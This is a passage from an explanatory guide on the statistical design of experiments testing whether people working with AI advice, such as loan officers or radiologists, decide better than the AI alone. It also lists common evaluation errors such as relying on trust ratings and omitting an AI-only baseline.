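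*n* = 7.85 × (*q* − *g*²) / *g*²

Here *g* is the gain, 0.02, and *q* is the share of judgments in which exactly one of the two answers is right. In the knee study, this was true of the team's and the AI's answers on 452 of 1,548 judgments, so *q* was 0.29. It was true of the first judgments and the final decisions on only 79, so *q* was 0.05.

| Comparison | Judgments needed to detect a two-point gain |
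|---|---|
| Final decisions with the same people's first judgments | About 1,000 |
| Final decisions with the AI alone | About 5,700 |
| Advice with an explanation and advice without one, on different cases | About 6,000 of each |

The last row assumes accuracies of 80% and 82%. So an experiment can be large enough to show that the AI helped, but far too small to show that the team beats the AI or that the explanation contributed anything.

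These figures also hold only if every judgment is independent. If 20 officers all judge the same applications, their judgments won't be, because an application that misleads one officer will often mislead others. If the correlation between officers' results on the same application is 0.1, the lender has to multiply the total number of judgments by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Comparing the team with the AI then takes about 16,600 judgments, or 830 applications per officer, which is about five months of full-time work at an hour each. Giving every officer different applications would reduce the number to about 285 each.

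The number of officers matters too. If officers' true gains from the AI vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting an average gain of 2 points would take about 49 officers, however many applications each judged. This applies if the lender wants to predict how the system will work for officers who weren't in the test. If its 20 officers are the only people who will ever use the system and all of them take part, the lender can ignore this source of uncertainty.

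Many organizations will find it too expensive to detect a two-point gain. They can test for a larger one. In the example, detecting a five-point gain would take only about 130 shared applications per officer. Otherwise, they should report the range of gains and losses that the data allow, instead of treating a nonsignificant result as proof that the explanation made no difference.

The test also has to include enough AI errors to measure how often officers catch them. With 100 errors, the lender can estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. Officers who see many errors may become more skeptical than they would be at work, so the extra errors allowed in step 2 shouldn't be so frequent that the AI seems broken. As in the unaided test, the lender should weight the results to reflect how often the AI errs in practice.

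Splitting the results by expertise requires an even larger sample. In the knee study, eight radiologists were more specialized and four were less specialized, and Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small to compare reliably. A lender with few officers could instead use each officer's score from step 1 directly in the analysis, which keeps more information than sorting the officers into two groups.

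### Common errors

Some evaluations use ratings of trust as the outcome. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers disagree about what trust in AI means, and a high rating can't show whether the trust is deserved. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An evaluator can ask about trust to learn whether people will use a system, but should measure reliance from the decisions those people make.

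Another error is to test the interface on people who won't use it. Crowd workers are cheaper than loan officers, but they lack the knowledge officers could use to correct the AI. They may also react differently to the order in which information appears, as the contrast between the meal and knee experiments suggests. A crowd study can reveal confusing labels before officers see the screen, but it can't provide an estimate of how accurate officers will be.

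Many studies don't test the AI alone. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, of which 76 reported positive results. A positive result doesn't show that the person added anything. The knee radiologists' result would count as positive because their accuracy rose from 76% to 77% with AI, but the AI alone reached 80%.

Even the right comparison can be useless if the sample is small. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* compares an expert, an AI and the two together on ten patients. The AI's average accuracy was 73%, so it probably made only about three errors for the expert to catch. For one group of patients, the AI's accuracy could have been anywhere from 40% to 90%.

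Finally, Ferrario and colleagues recommend weighing the size of the team's improvement against the extra time, effort and training it requires, since a report that the team did better may omit both. If an explanation adds 10 minutes to each application and corrects one decision in 100, the lender spends almost 17 hours on each correction, which may be worthwhile for a business loan but not for a small credit card limit. The lender should also repeat at least a smaller version of the test when the developers update the model.
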